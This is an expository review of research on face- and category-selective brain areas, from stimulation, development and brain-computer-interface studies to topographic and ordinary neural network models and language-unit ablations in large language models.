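Researchers can also stimulate the face area through electrodes implanted in patients with severe epilepsy, who can describe the effect. Caltech recounts a case from 2012 in which a patient said that the face of the person in front of him had "metamorphosed". Its features seemed to droop, and another person's face seemed to stretch. Neither sham stimulation nor current through a nearby pair of electrodes had this effect.

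The patient saw only slight, vague changes when he looked at a television or a balloon, but he looked at each in just one trial. He also made no more mistakes than usual in naming photographs of famous people, though with only five photographs a small effect could have been missed. The stimulation therefore distorted how faces looked to him without clearly preventing him from identifying them.

Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, tested objects more thoroughly in another patient. When they stimulated his face area, he reported seeing an illusory face, whatever object he was looking at. While looking at a box, he briefly saw two eyes and a mouth. Stimulating nearby sites that responded more strongly to colour produced illusory rainbows. He reported no other change in the objects.

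All three readings predict that stimulating this patch should make the patient see something like a face, because strong activity there normally indicates a face on a map or in a low-dimensional code as well as in a module. The readings differ on whether stimulation should also change how the box looks. It should if the patch's weak response to a box helps to represent the box. Schalk and colleagues concluded that some regions take part in only one mental process, and that information that scientists can decode from a region need not affect behaviour.

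That conclusion depends on one person's descriptions of brief experiences. He might not have noticed a small change in the box while a face was appearing on it, and the rest of his visual cortex was still representing the box normally. Discover's *Facephenes* adds that the translated transcript doesn't make clear whether the faces were separate from the objects or part of them. If the ball itself came to look like a head, the result would fit a shared code much better.

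The effects also vary between sites and patients. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* describes stimulation at 52 sites in the fusiform area, 24 of them face-selective. Patients reported that faces looked distorted when some, but not all, of the face-selective sites were stimulated. The researchers call these reports anecdotal because they had no time for properly controlled tests at the bedside. According to *Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition*, a few patients suddenly could not recognise whose face they were seeing when face-selective regions in the right hemisphere were stimulated, in effect a temporary prosopagnosia.

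Electrical stimulation also affects regions beyond the site where the current enters. In a patient with electrodes throughout the face network, *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* found that stimulating one face-selective region reduced face selectivity in others, including some in the opposite hemisphere. An effect specific to faces is therefore evidence for a specialised network, but weaker evidence that the stimulated patch processes faces by itself.

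### When stimulation changes an apple

Experiments on monkeys can run for thousands of trials, although the animals can't describe what they see. In *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017) trained macaques to look one way if two successive pictures were the same and the other way if they were different. When the researchers stimulated a face patch during the second of two identical faces, the monkeys nearly always answered "different". The effect depended on placing the electrode precisely at the centre of the patch.

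Stimulation had no effect on how monkeys saw many non-face objects, but it changed their answers for some, including apples and cartoon houses that looked a little like faces. This seems to contradict the human result. The two results could both hold if the monkey saw an illusory face on the second apple and so correctly answered that the pictures looked different. But this explanation works only if the illusory face appears mainly on objects whose shape suits it, because if stimulation added a visible face to everything, the monkey should have given that answer for all objects.

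More surprisingly, stimulation also affected the monkey's perception of some objects that did not activate the stimulated patch at all. Doris Tsao, who led the research, wanted to learn whether the brain uses face cells' small responses to objects such as apples and clocks. Where the patch did not respond to an object, the brain had no response to use, so the effect cannot show that the patch normally helps the monkey see that object. A possible explanation, reported by Caltech, is that stimulation may have influenced the rearmost face patch, which is less selective and does respond to the affected objects. That patch is probably an earlier stage of face processing.

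These results count against a module whose activity can affect only the perception of faces. They don't show that the weak responses are part of a general code for objects, because stimulation adds strong artificial activity rather than removing a weak natural response. A more direct test would be to silence the patch while a monkey distinguishes apples from similar round objects, and to compare any impairment with that for objects that look nothing like a face.

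### Making monkeys leave their usual patterns

The corresponding test for a low-dimensional code is whether an animal can produce activity outside the usual few dimensions when that would benefit it. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) had two monkeys move a cursor through a brain-computer interface, using activity recorded from 85 to 91 electrode channels in each monkey's primary motor cortex. The monkeys earned juice by steering the cursor to one of eight targets.

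Each day, the researchers first recorded how the channels normally rose and fell together, and summarised this with ten factors, each a weighted combination of channels. These factors defined the manifold for that day. The interface converted channels to factors and then factors to cursor velocity, so the researchers could change the rules at either step. If they shuffled the factors before the second step, the monkey's usual patterns of activity had new effects but could still control the cursor. Good control required new patterns if they shuffled the channels before the first step.

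In a simplified case, two neurons always fire at equal rates, such as (5, 5) or (10, 10), and a cursor moves right when the sum of the rates rises. If the cursor is changed to move left when the sum rises, the monkey only needs to use its old patterns for the opposite directions. If the cursor instead follows the difference between the rates, every old pattern gives a difference of zero, and the monkey has to make one neuron fire more than the other. In the real experiment, the old patterns still moved the cursor a little, and the researchers chose changes of both kinds that initially harmed performance equally.

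The monkeys regained good control within a session when the solution lay inside the manifold, but mostly failed to when it lay outside. When the researchers restored the original rules, control was briefly worse after inside changes, as one would expect if the monkeys had something to unlearn, but not after outside changes. The outside changes did not require single channels to shift their tuning more than the inside changes did, and for one monkey the researchers made the number of possible shuffles equal for both kinds.

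This is stronger evidence than a count of dimensions in a recording, because the manifold predicted what the monkeys would find hard to learn. But the best estimate for a single day ranged from 4 to 16 dimensions, and Sadtler and colleagues say the true number probably depends on what the animal is doing, so the result doesn't mean that the motor cortex has exactly ten. The limit on learning also applied to a few hundred trials on one day, and they suggest that the manifold might expand or turn with several days of practice.

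A later experiment tested the order in which patterns occur. In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2024), Emily Oby and her colleagues challenged monkeys to reverse a natural sequence of motor cortex activity. If activity usually passes through points A, B, C and D, each point is possible, so a limit on the dimensions alone would not rule out D, C, B, A. But according to Carnegie Mellon University, the monkeys could not reverse the sequence, even with a reward and visual feedback showing them what to do. In a commentary on the published version, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (2025), Orsborn makes the more cautious claim that these sequences cannot change rapidly.

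People using a similar interface seem to have more freedom in some respects. *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* reports that two participants could hold their motor cortex activity steady when a movement required it. This contradicts the view that the motor cortex simply plays out a fixed pattern once it has started. It doesn't directly contradict the monkey result, since holding activity at one point is different from reversing a path.

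This evidence doesn't depend on where the neurons are in the tissue, so it supports low-dimensional codes without counting against maps or modules. It also comes from the motor cortex, where the body limits which patterns are useful. A face patch may not have the same limits.

### Growing up without seeing faces

If the face area is an innate module, it should develop without any experience of faces. If an older map guides its development, experience should be necessary, and the face area should appear where the map already suits faces, such as in cortex that responds most to the centre of gaze. The low-dimensional reading does not predict its location. These experiments therefore test innateness and the role of maps more than they test whether the adult area has a sharp boundary.

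Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, raised macaques that saw no faces in their first months. As Op de Beeck and colleagues recount, scans at eight to nine months showed areas for other categories, such as hands, in their usual places, along with the usual regions that prefer the centre or periphery of the visual field. But the monkeys had no face patches, which normally develop in the cortex that prefers the centre of gaze. This is strong evidence against a face area that appears regardless of experience, and fits the idea that monkeys acquire one by looking directly at faces.

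Human infants develop some selectivity early. One set of scans of infants aged four to six months showed a stronger response to faces than to scenes in the underside of the temporal lobe, but no clear preference for faces over objects. *Selective responses to faces, scenes, and bodies in the ventral visual pathway of infants* (Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) used a scanner coil designed for infants and found responses selective for each of the three categories, in the locations of the adult areas, in infants between two and nine months old. The face area therefore doesn't need years of practice to develop, which is a problem for accounts that attribute it to slowly acquired expertise. But a two-month-old has already seen many faces, mostly from close up. In newborns less than four days old, electrical responses recorded from the scalp differed between upright and inverted face-like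 patterns of dots, but not between upright and scrambled ones.

Findings from people blind from birth are harder to explain with the map of the visual field. In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face selectivity in the lateral fusiform gyrus*, Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020) scanned blind people while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. Touching faces evoked selective responses in roughly the place where sighted people have the fusiform face area. Op de Beeck and colleagues describe a similar experiment with sounds, such as laughing and chewing for faces, in which the layout of responses to faces, bodies, objects and scenes resembled that of sighted people looking at pictures. These participants had never directed their gaze at a face, and some had no retinas, so a preference for the centre of gaze can't be necessary for the face area to be where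 it is.

The results from the monkeys and the blind participants may be compatible. Blind people know faces by touch and voices by ear, so the participants had experience of people without seeing them. The monkeys could see, and cortex that would otherwise have become selective for faces may have become selective for the hands and objects they saw. Both results would fit if the area's location depends partly on its connections, for example to regions that deal with people, and if the area needs some relevant input to become selective.

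### How reading finds its place

The visual word form area develops only when people learn to read, so researchers can examine the role of connections before the area exists. Saygin, Osher and colleagues (2016), in *Connectivity precedes function in the development of the visual word form area*, scanned the same children at age five, before they could read, and at eight. The pattern of fibres connecting each part of the left fusiform gyrus with the rest of the brain at five, especially with the language regions, predicted where the word area would be at eight. The connections help to determine where the area develops but don't produce it by themselves, since illiterate adults have no word area.

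Findings differ on what the cortex that becomes the word area does before a child learns to read. Op de Beeck and colleagues describe a study in which children were scanned repeatedly during their first year of school. The word area emerged in cortex with no obvious earlier selectivity, apart from a weak preference for tools. In *Cortical recycling in high-level visual cortex during childhood development*, Nordt, Gomez and colleagues (2021) followed children for one to five years. Areas selective for words and faces grew while areas selective for limbs shrank, and the gains in selectivity for words and faces were linked to the loss for limbs. Children may therefore reuse some cortex that was already selective, rather than only using cortex that was not.

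That change is hard to reconcile with modules whose territory is fixed from birth. It could occur in a module with a movable border, or in a map where practice with faces and words enlarges their share. To distinguish these two accounts, researchers would need to see whether tissue at a moving border switches directly from responding most to limbs to responding most to faces, or first responds most to something in between.

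Training experiments can also separate the effect of a stimulus's appearance from the effect of its use. In one experiment that Op de Beeck and colleagues describe, adults learned to read an artificial script whose letters were photographs of faces. Selectivity for these faces became greater in the left fusiform gyrus, where word responses are usually strongest, than in the right. A map of visual features alone would not predict this, because the pictures were still faces. Appearance also matters. Young monkeys trained for eight months with new sets of symbols developed areas selective for those symbols, and the areas were in somewhat similar places in animals that had learned the same symbols.

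## Artificial networks laid out on a simulated cortical sheet

Researchers give each unit of an artificial network a fixed place on a flat sheet and train the network on photographs, adding a general pressure that makes neighbouring units respond alike or keeps connections short. If patches that respond to faces and places then appear, a cortex could in principle develop them without any rule about faces. In a simulation, researchers can also remove either the faces or the preference for short connections. Experimenters can raise a monkey that never sees a face, but they can't remove its cortex's preference for short connections.

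### Fitting a map to a trained network

The simplest method leaves the network unchanged and arranges its features afterwards. In *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, Doshi and Konkle (2023) started with AlexNet, the photograph classifier that Bao and colleagues had used to define their object space. The activity of the 4,096 units in AlexNet's second-to-last layer represents each photograph as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Doshi and Konkle fitted a self-organising map, a grid of 20 by 20 new units, to 50,000 of these points. Each map unit has its own position in the same space, which is its tuning.

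For each photograph, the algorithm finds the map unit whose tuning is closest to the photograph's point. It then moves that unit and its neighbours on the grid towards the point:

w_new = w_old + L × h × (x − w_old), with h = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here w is a unit's tuning, x is the photograph's point, and L is the learning rate, which starts at 0.3 and shrinks. The distance d is measured across the grid from the unit tuned closest to x, and σ sets how far that unit's influence reaches. At the start σ is 10, so the closest unit moves 30 per cent of the way to the photograph and a unit ten squares away moves 18 per cent. Once σ has shrunk to 1, a unit two squares away moves only 14 per cent as far as the closest one. The large shared movements at the start put the whole grid in order, and the later small ones let each unit specialise.

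The finished map had large regions that preferred animals or inanimate objects, and others that preferred big or small things. It also had a cluster of face-selective units, mostly in the animal region, and a cluster of scene-selective units, mostly in the inanimate region, much as in the brain. The layout was almost the same (correlations of 0.93 for animacy and 0.85 for size) when the pictures were replaced with distorted versions that kept an object's texture and rough form but people could not recognise. Zones for animals and objects can therefore arise from visual features alone.

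Other parts of the layout did not match the human cortex. The map separated big animals from small ones, but this split was already present in AlexNet's features, so the mapping did not cause it. The map also had a cluster for cars, which the brain lacks, and no separate cluster for bodies.

The method itself makes the map smooth. The grid starts out spread over the two directions along which the photographs differ most, and the neighbour term h keeps neighbouring units similar. The finding is therefore which preferences take up large, separate regions, not the smoothness. To test this, Doshi and Konkle kept the neighbour term and removed the learned features. When they fitted the map to an untrained AlexNet or to raw pixels, the animacy and size zones disappeared.

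### Adding a spatial term to training

A self-organising map cannot influence the features it arranges. Hyodong Lee and colleagues (2020) instead made layout part of the network's training. Training adjusts the strengths of a network's connections, called weights, to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network does its task badly. Lee's team added a term to the loss that is high when the similarity of two units' responses does not match their distance on the sheet. They found clusters of face-selective units in the trained network.

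Margalit, Lee and colleagues, in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, extended this to a whole series of layers. Their model is the topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN), and its loss is

Loss = L_task + α × (SL₁ + SL₂ + …)

where each SL is the spatial loss of one layer and α sets how much layout matters. Within a neighbourhood on the sheet,

SL = 1 − corr(r, D), with D = 1 / (d + 1)

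For each pair of units, r is the correlation between their responses and d is the distance between them. The outer correlation runs over all the pairs. Suppose three pairs lie 1, 3 and 9 apart, so that D is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. If their responses correlate at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.16, r is proportional to D, so the spatial loss is zero. If the correlations come in the reverse order, the loss is about 1.96, close to its maximum of 2.

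Lee's version instead averaged the absolute difference between r and D. If no two units on a sheet are more than 0.2 apart, D is at least 0.83 for every pair, so Lee's version pushes all the units towards nearly identical responses. The TDANN's version only requires similarity to fall with distance, whatever the size of the sheet.

The TDANN was trained to match altered copies of the same photograph and distinguish them from other photographs, without object labels. After training, an early layer had a smooth map of orientation with pinwheels, though fewer than in macaques. A later layer had patches for faces, bodies, written characters and places. Margalit and colleagues compared this layer with brain scans of eight people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, using the same localiser pictures and thresholds for both. They scored the overlap between pairs of categories from 0 to 1, where 0.5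 means that selectivity for one category is unrelated to selectivity for the other.

| | Human cortex | TDANN | TDANN without the spatial term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human category patterns (rank correlation) | 0.72–0.75 between people | 0.69–0.73 | 0.65–0.68 |
| Patches | A few per category | Similar number and size | None |
| Face–body overlap | 0.66–0.72 | 0.63–0.71 | No higher than face–place overlap |
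| Face–place overlap | 0.40–0.45 | 0.14–0.26 | No lower than face–body overlap |

The model separated faces from places more sharply than the brain does. It also had patches for objects, which the scans did not show, and a large place patch with face patches on either side.

Removing the spatial term (α = 0) abolished the patches but hardly changed the relations between the categories' response patterns, which agrees with the earlier point that layout and format can vary separately. The spatial term did, however, lower the object layer's effective dimensionality, a measure of how many directions its responses vary along, from about 28 to 13, compared with 17 in the human scans. Units that have to resemble their neighbours can vary less independently, so pressure towards a map also lowers the code's dimensionality. The agreement with the human figure is weaker evidence of a match than it appears,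 because each voxel averages over many neurons and a unit does not.

The good match is partly due to choices that the researchers made in advance. They set α to 0.25 because that value agreed best with the brain data, although the same value suited several different measurements. They also arranged the units before training. This type of network applies the same filter at every place in the image, so changing one unit also changes its distant copies, and most layouts could never become smooth. The researchers therefore trained an ordinary network, swapped units until neighbours responded similarly to striped patterns, fixed the positions and reset all the weights. Stripes contain no faces, so this procedure did not build in a face patch, but the cortex does not go through a similar round of training and resetting.

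The spatial term was not enough by itself. At the same α, a version trained to name objects formed no category-selective patches. Versions trained on noise or simple artificial patterns developed maps like those in the primary visual cortex, but not a realistic layout of categories. The model resembles the monkeys raised without seeing faces in that its visual input determines which patches it can form.

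### Making long connections expensive

Similar neighbours are an indirect way to save wiring. The interactive topographic network of Nicholas Blauch, Marlene Behrmann and David Plaut (2022) penalises long connections directly. One simple penalty of this kind is

λ × Σ w²d²

where w is the strength of a connection, d is its length, and λ is the price of wiring. A connection of length 3 costs nine times as much as an equally strong one of length 1. Each unit therefore gets most of its input from nearby, and units that need the same input end up close together. If λ is zero, length costs nothing and the penalty no longer favours any layout.

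According to Doshi and Konkle, Blauch's team replaced the last stages of an ordinary network with three sheets of excitatory and inhibitory units. After training on faces, objects and scenes, the sheets showed increasing clustering by category, and the specialisation was strong but not fully modular. But this choice of training pictures already singles out faces and scenes, so the result is weaker evidence that general learning is enough to produce such specialisation.

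Margalit and colleagues also scored a version trained on the same general photographs as the TDANN. Its selectivity changed about as smoothly across the sheet as in the brain, and its patches were about the right size, but it had more than twice as many patches as the brain. Face and body selectivity were almost unrelated, with an overlap of 0.52. Each model therefore reproduced some features of the human layout that the other missed, although the TDANN came closer overall.

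The TDANN also reduced wiring, although its loss contains no wiring term. It has no connections within a layer, so the researchers estimated how much fibre would be needed to link the active clusters in one layer to those in the next, and found that the total fell as α rose.

A sheet can become organised without a penalty on responses or wires. In the doctoral thesis *Action-related organization of object representations in human visual cortex and topographic models*, Cortinovis describes a model by Qian and colleagues (2024) in which local connections between neighbouring units were enough to produce category clusters and larger zones for animacy and size.

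### A layout that predicts where people see best

In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of copied filters by letting every unit learn its own weights. Their all-topographic neural network (All-TNN) has six sheets, and its spatial term encourages neighbouring units to have similar weights rather than similar responses. The network learned to name 565 kinds of object. Its first sheet developed a smooth orientation map with pinwheels, and its last developed clusters for faces, places and tools.

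This model also provides the cleanest control, an otherwise identical network trained on the same photographs and task without the smoothness term. Its selective units were scattered. So the regularities in natural images, such as the resemblance between neighbouring points, do not produce a smooth map by themselves.

A layout might also affect behaviour. People recognise objects better in some parts of the visual field than in others, and the best parts differ by kind of object. Lu and colleagues measured these differences in 30 people, who saw objects from 16 categories, each shown for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 positions. They compared the maps of human accuracy with the networks' maps.

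| Network | Correlation with human accuracy maps | Correlation for differences between categories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with copied filters | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Separate weights, no smoothness term | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| All-TNN (α = 10) | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| TDANN | −0.08 | 0.11 |
| Best score that noise in the human data allows | 0.87 | 0.67 |

In the middle column, about two thirds of the improvement over the ordinary network came from removing copied filters, and the rest came from the smoothness term. For differences between categories, the smoothness term contributed more. Even the best network fell far short of the maximum the data allow.

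The TDANN had the most brain-like patches in Margalit's comparison but did badly here, partly because its copied filters detect the same features everywhere. The type of training also matters. An All-TNN trained to match altered copies of photographs had similar maps to the one trained on names, but did not predict the differences between categories at all (−0.01). A realistic layout of patches therefore doesn't guarantee that a model processes images as people do.

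### What a layout costs and saves

A spatial term usually makes a network slightly worse at its task. In the TDANN it lowered object-naming accuracy, measured with a simple readout after training, from 48.5 to 43.9 per cent. The All-TNN named 34.5 to 36.0 per cent of objects correctly, depending on α, compared with 43.2 per cent for the ordinary network. Most of that gap is not due to the smoothness term, because the version with separate weights and no smoothness term reached only 36.9 per cent.

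In return, the layout may save energy. Lu and colleagues estimated how much energy each network's activity would use if its units were neurons. The smoothness term lowered the estimate by 36 per cent at α = 10 and by 63 per cent at α = 100. The term also made many units redundant. The network developed varied feature detectors where the photographs contained useful information, usually the centre, and near-duplicates elsewhere. Deleting a quarter of the units from the uniform regions of the α = 10 network reduced its accuracy from 36 to 29 per cent, while deleting as many from the varied regions reduced it to 10 per cent. When the researchers shifted all the training photographs towards one corner, the varied region moved with them.

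These savings could have led evolution to favour maps, but the networks don't show that they did. The estimate covers activity but leaves out the resources needed to grow and maintain fibres, and a brain under pressure to save energy might do so in other ways.

Some newer models try to keep the layout without the loss of accuracy. According to Cortinovis, TopoNets (2025) does this by changing the spatial term, in language models as well as vision models. TopoLM, another topographic language model, combines next-word prediction with a smoothness term, and its units form clusters for particular kinds of text. The units in the visual models start out in the order of the image, but a language model has no retina or visual field, so its clusters cannot be left over from a map of position.

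### Hands and tools

Faces and places look very different, so almost any visual map should separate them. Hands and tools are a harder test. They also look different, and hands are classed as animate and tools as inanimate, yet the areas selective for them are neighbours on the outer side of the left hemisphere and partly overlap.

In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025) scanned 18 people as they looked at body parts and objects. The categories were matched for perceived shape and orientation, and in other ratings people associated hands and tools most strongly with action. On the outer side of the left hemisphere, responses to bodies, hands, tools and other manipulable objects formed an overlapping sequence, with the body parts and objects most closely tied to action in the middle. Topographic networks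 reproduced the division between animate and inanimate things found on the underside of the brain but had no layout based on action.

Selectivity within the patches differs too. In *Comparing Object Selectivity in Visual Cortex and Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Cortinovis, Hebart and Bracci (2025) showed the same 200 pictures to three people and the TDANN. They measured selectivity with the index that Tsao and colleagues had used for face neurons, replacing faces with the preferred category. Even the 25 most selective tool units fell short of the usual two-to-one criterion (an index of one third).

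| Preferred category | Index in the brain | Index in the TDANN |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Hands | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Tools | 0.42 | 0.25 |

The tool units did not respond significantly more to tools than to the other inanimate objects. When pictures kept only local texture, body units still preferred bodies (0.23) and hand units weakly preferred hands (0.11), but the tool preference almost vanished. The model's patches therefore seem to depend partly on texture. It is unclear whether the brain's patches depend on it less, because people had not yet viewed the distorted pictures in the scanner.

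These failures count against the current models more than against the idea of a general spatial pressure. A spatial term brings together whatever the task makes similar, and matching photographs gives a network no reason to treat a hammer like a hand. A network that also had to control an arm might put them side by side. The failures do show that visual similarity plus smoothness is not a complete account of the object areas. (The models' record is not uniformly bad. Cortinovis reports that food-selective units in the TDANN form two clusters with different properties, and the human brain also has two food clusters.)

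### What a simulated patch can prove

These models support stronger conclusions about the localiser than about how the brain develops. The TDANN was trained to favour smooth maps and had no separate component for faces, yet thresholding its selectivity gave patches of about the same number and size as in human scans. The researchers also generated the pictures that best drive each region and judged by eye that these changed smoothly across the sheet. The model therefore shows how thresholding a smooth map can produce patches, whether or not the cortex learns in a similar way.

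A simulation can show that a rule about faces is unnecessary under its own assumptions, but one may have evolved anyway, so the brain's patches did not necessarily arise from a general pressure. The models also produce similar patches through different mechanisms: a neighbour term in a self-organising map, similar responses or similar weights between neighbouring units, short wires, or local connections. This makes the idea of a general pressure more plausible, because it does not depend on one formula. It also means that a match to the brain's layout cannot identify which mechanism the cortex uses.

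The spatial terms also don't explain where the patches lie. They depend only on distances between units, so a layout and its mirror image score the same. But in people, the place area is reliably nearer the middle of the brain than the face area is. Something else has to fix the map's orientation, such as the visual-field map that the object areas inherit or their connections to the rest of the brain.

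Comparing people is one way to test such influences in real brains. Words usually evoke stronger responses in the left hemisphere and faces in the right, and one explanation is that the two compete for the same cortex and words displace faces from the left. If so, people whose word responses lie further to the left should have face responses further to the right. Blauch and colleagues found no such relation when they measured selectivity for words and faces relative to objects. In a larger dataset, the more a person's face selectivity favoured the right hemisphere, the more their tool selectivity tended to favour the left, as more general local competition would predict. But the side that faces favoured also matched the side that handled social information elsewhere in the temporal lobe, and was opposite to the side that handled language. The TDANN and the All-TNN cannot reproduce this pattern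 because they have neither two hemispheres nor any language or social areas to connect to.

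## Selective units in ordinary artificial networks

Most artificial networks have no simulated cortical sheet. In an ordinary layer, each unit adds up weighted signals from the previous layer, and no unit is next to any other. If we swap two units and move their connections with them, the network produces the same outputs. In the early layers of an image network, units do have positions in the picture, but the different feature detectors at each position have no order. The map reading therefore doesn't apply, and neither does the anatomical definition of a module, which requires a boundary on a surface. A looser definition does apply, in which a module is any group of units that does one job and little else. The alternative to such modules is a population code, in which many units each contribute to recognising many things.

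### Applying the localiser to units

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024), Prince, Alvarez and Konkle tested these readings on AlexNet, the image network that Bao and colleagues had used. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs. Like the TDANN, it learned through self-supervised training, matching altered copies of the same photograph instead of using labels. The training also required each output number to carry different information.

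The researchers then showed the network the pictures used to locate category-selective areas in the Natural Scenes Dataset. The set contained 288 pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, plus 144 scrambled images. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to every other kind of picture. In one late layer, 35.7 per cent of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words.

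In an untrained copy with random weights, the figure was still 14.6 per cent. *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020) had already reported face-selective units in an untrained AlexNet. But the untrained units had weaker preferences, with an average t of 6.6 compared with 13.4 after training. Unlike the trained units' preferences, theirs did not carry over to a second set of pictures, which were in colour and showed more varied objects.

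With so many pictures, a t test can detect very small differences. If a unit's average responses to faces and objects differ by only 0.3 standard deviations, 288 pictures of each give a t of about 3.6. A random unit could reach that by responding to a dark patch that happens to be common in one set of face pictures. In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) also found that selectivity in an untrained network of a different design did not generalise to new picture sets. There is therefore only weak evidence that untrained networks contain units selective for faces in general.

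The share of selective units also depends on the network, layer and criterion. In the last stage of eight self-supervised networks, Janini and Cichy classified only 3.6 per cent of units as face-selective and 3.2 per cent as scene-selective.

### What the network loses without its face units

To measure recognition, Prince and colleagues added a final layer and trained it to identify ImageNet's 1,000 categories from the network's features. They penalised the layer's connections so that each category would depend on only a few units. About 85 per cent of the weights were close to zero after training, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The correct category was among the network's top five predictions for 61.5 per cent of pictures.

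They then set the output of every face-selective unit they had found, across all layers, to zero and recorded how much accuracy fell in each of the 1,000 categories. These 1,000 changes form the ablation's profile. They did the same for body, scene and word units. The profiles of different ablations were nearly uncorrelated (mean r = 0.02), and those for face and scene units were weakly negatively correlated (r = −0.21).

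If two ablations both lowered accuracy by about 20 points in every category, with unrelated variations around that average, their profiles would be uncorrelated, so a correlation near zero doesn't establish that each ablation spared what the others damaged. The researchers therefore also examined the ten categories where accuracy fell most when the face units were removed. They used half the test pictures to find these categories and the other half to measure the damage. Removing the face units lowered accuracy in these categories by 53.2 points on average, while removing the scene units raised it by 2.4 points. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units affected all categories roughly equally.

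The categories most affected by the loss of face units included several dog breeds, as well as seat belts and cradles, whose pictures often contain people. The loss of word units affected padlocks, wallets and dust jackets, but also insects. So the face units are not used only for human faces, but because ImageNet has no "face" category, this test could not compare the damage to dog recognition with the damage to recognising people.

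The more strongly a category activated a group of units before the ablation, the worse the network became at recognising it afterwards (mean r = −0.57). The strength of activation accounts for about a third of the variation between categories. The units' moderate responses to other categories were therefore useful to the network, so a strict module is a poor description of these units. Researchers have found it hard to establish that the face area's response to a chair is similarly useful, and this result doesn't show that the brain also uses such responses.

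### One feature space with selective parts

Prince and colleagues call their account contrastive coding. The training task requires the network to distinguish every photograph from every other, so its features depend on the whole range of pictures in its training set. Faces resemble each other and differ from most other things, so they form a cluster in activity space. Some units respond along directions that point towards this cluster, and a localiser identifies them as face-selective. Other units in the same layer respond along directions that point towards scenes or words.

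On this account, what a unit responds to depends on everything the layer has to distinguish, as in a population code, but recognising a particular category depends on a small set of units, as with modules. The success of the sparse final layer supports the second claim, because it shows that recognition doesn't require a connection to every unit. It can't show that brain areas use equally sparse connections.

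The researchers also used the units to predict scans from eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. To predict a voxel in the face area, the model could use only face-selective units, with positive weights and as few units as possible. The predicted average response of the face area correlated with the measured one at 0.58, compared with 0.69 for the place area, 0.48 for the body area and 0.28 for the word area. A network trained to recognise 3,372 people reached only 0.32 for the face area, which agrees with what Ratan Murty and colleagues found for specialised networks. However, the test used 515 photographs of everyday scenes, so a network trained on faces might still better predict how the area responds to different people.

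Janini and Cichy made a more demanding comparison by scanning 32 people as they looked at 40 kinds of picture, chosen to test known properties of the face and place areas, such as preferences for curved or straight-edged objects. The average response of the networks' face units had a correlation of 0.73 with that of the face area. For the scene units and the place area, the correlation was 0.93. Without pictures of the preferred category, the correlations were still 0.59 and 0.83, so the units also reproduced much of the areas' graded response to other pictures. As in the brain, face units preferred curved objects and scene units preferred straight-edged ones.

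The agreement is weaker across a wider range of objects. Van Dyck and Dobs (2026), in *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, analysed scans of three people who had seen pictures from hundreds of categories. They ranked the categories by how strongly each engaged selective features, both in the cortex and in artificial networks. The two rankings agreed only moderately. A few mostly semantic dimensions explained the cortical ranking, whereas the networks' ranking required more dimensions, most of them visual.

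These findings are compatible, because a network can have realistic face and scene units and still give prominence to the wrong categories elsewhere. Van Dyck and Dobs conclude that the cortex favours categories that matter to people, while current networks favour those that look distinctive. If they are right, learning from pictures can explain much of how a face unit responds, but cannot fully explain which categories get selective tissue.

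### When face and object recognition separate

Prince's network had a single task, but Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained networks to recognise both faces and objects. They had found that a network trained on only one of these tasks performs poorly on the other, so the two seem to need different features. The networks trained on both did well by dividing the work between largely separate sets of units. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages remained general and the final stages had parts dedicated to faces. Kanwisher, one of the researchers, took this as evidence that the brain has a separate face system because separation is the best solution.

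This is closer to a module than anything in Prince's network. But the researchers had already singled out faces by making the naming of individual people a separate training task. In a talk abstract on World Wide, they report that networks separated the two tasks less when food or cars replaced faces alongside objects. Training on two tasks is therefore not enough to produce strong separation.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that specialisation in much simpler networks appeared only if the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and appeared more readily if resources were scarce. The need for separable features could explain the result for cars, if telling cars apart uses many of the features that distinguish objects in general. They also found that building a network out of separate parts did not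 guarantee that each part specialised. So even a sharp structural boundary in a network, or perhaps a brain, is weak evidence about function unless someone also tests what each side does.

### A localiser for language models

Fedorenko's method for locating the human language areas also works on networks that process text. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave large language models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 non-words. These models pass a long list of numbers through a series of processing steps called transformer blocks. The researchers treated each number in the list after each block as a unit, so a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers in the list has 131,072 units. They ranked the units by the t value for sentences over non-words and took the top 1 per cent or less as the model's language units.

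They then set these units to zero in ten models and tested grammar and other language skills. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen other units, three times per model. Removing 0.125 per cent of the units (164 in the Llama model) had a large effect if they were language units, with a Cohen's d of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units. (Cohen's d is calculated like the d′ for face neurons, but from test scores.) With 1 per cent removed, one model that had correctly continued "The quick brown fox" could only repeat the word "fool".

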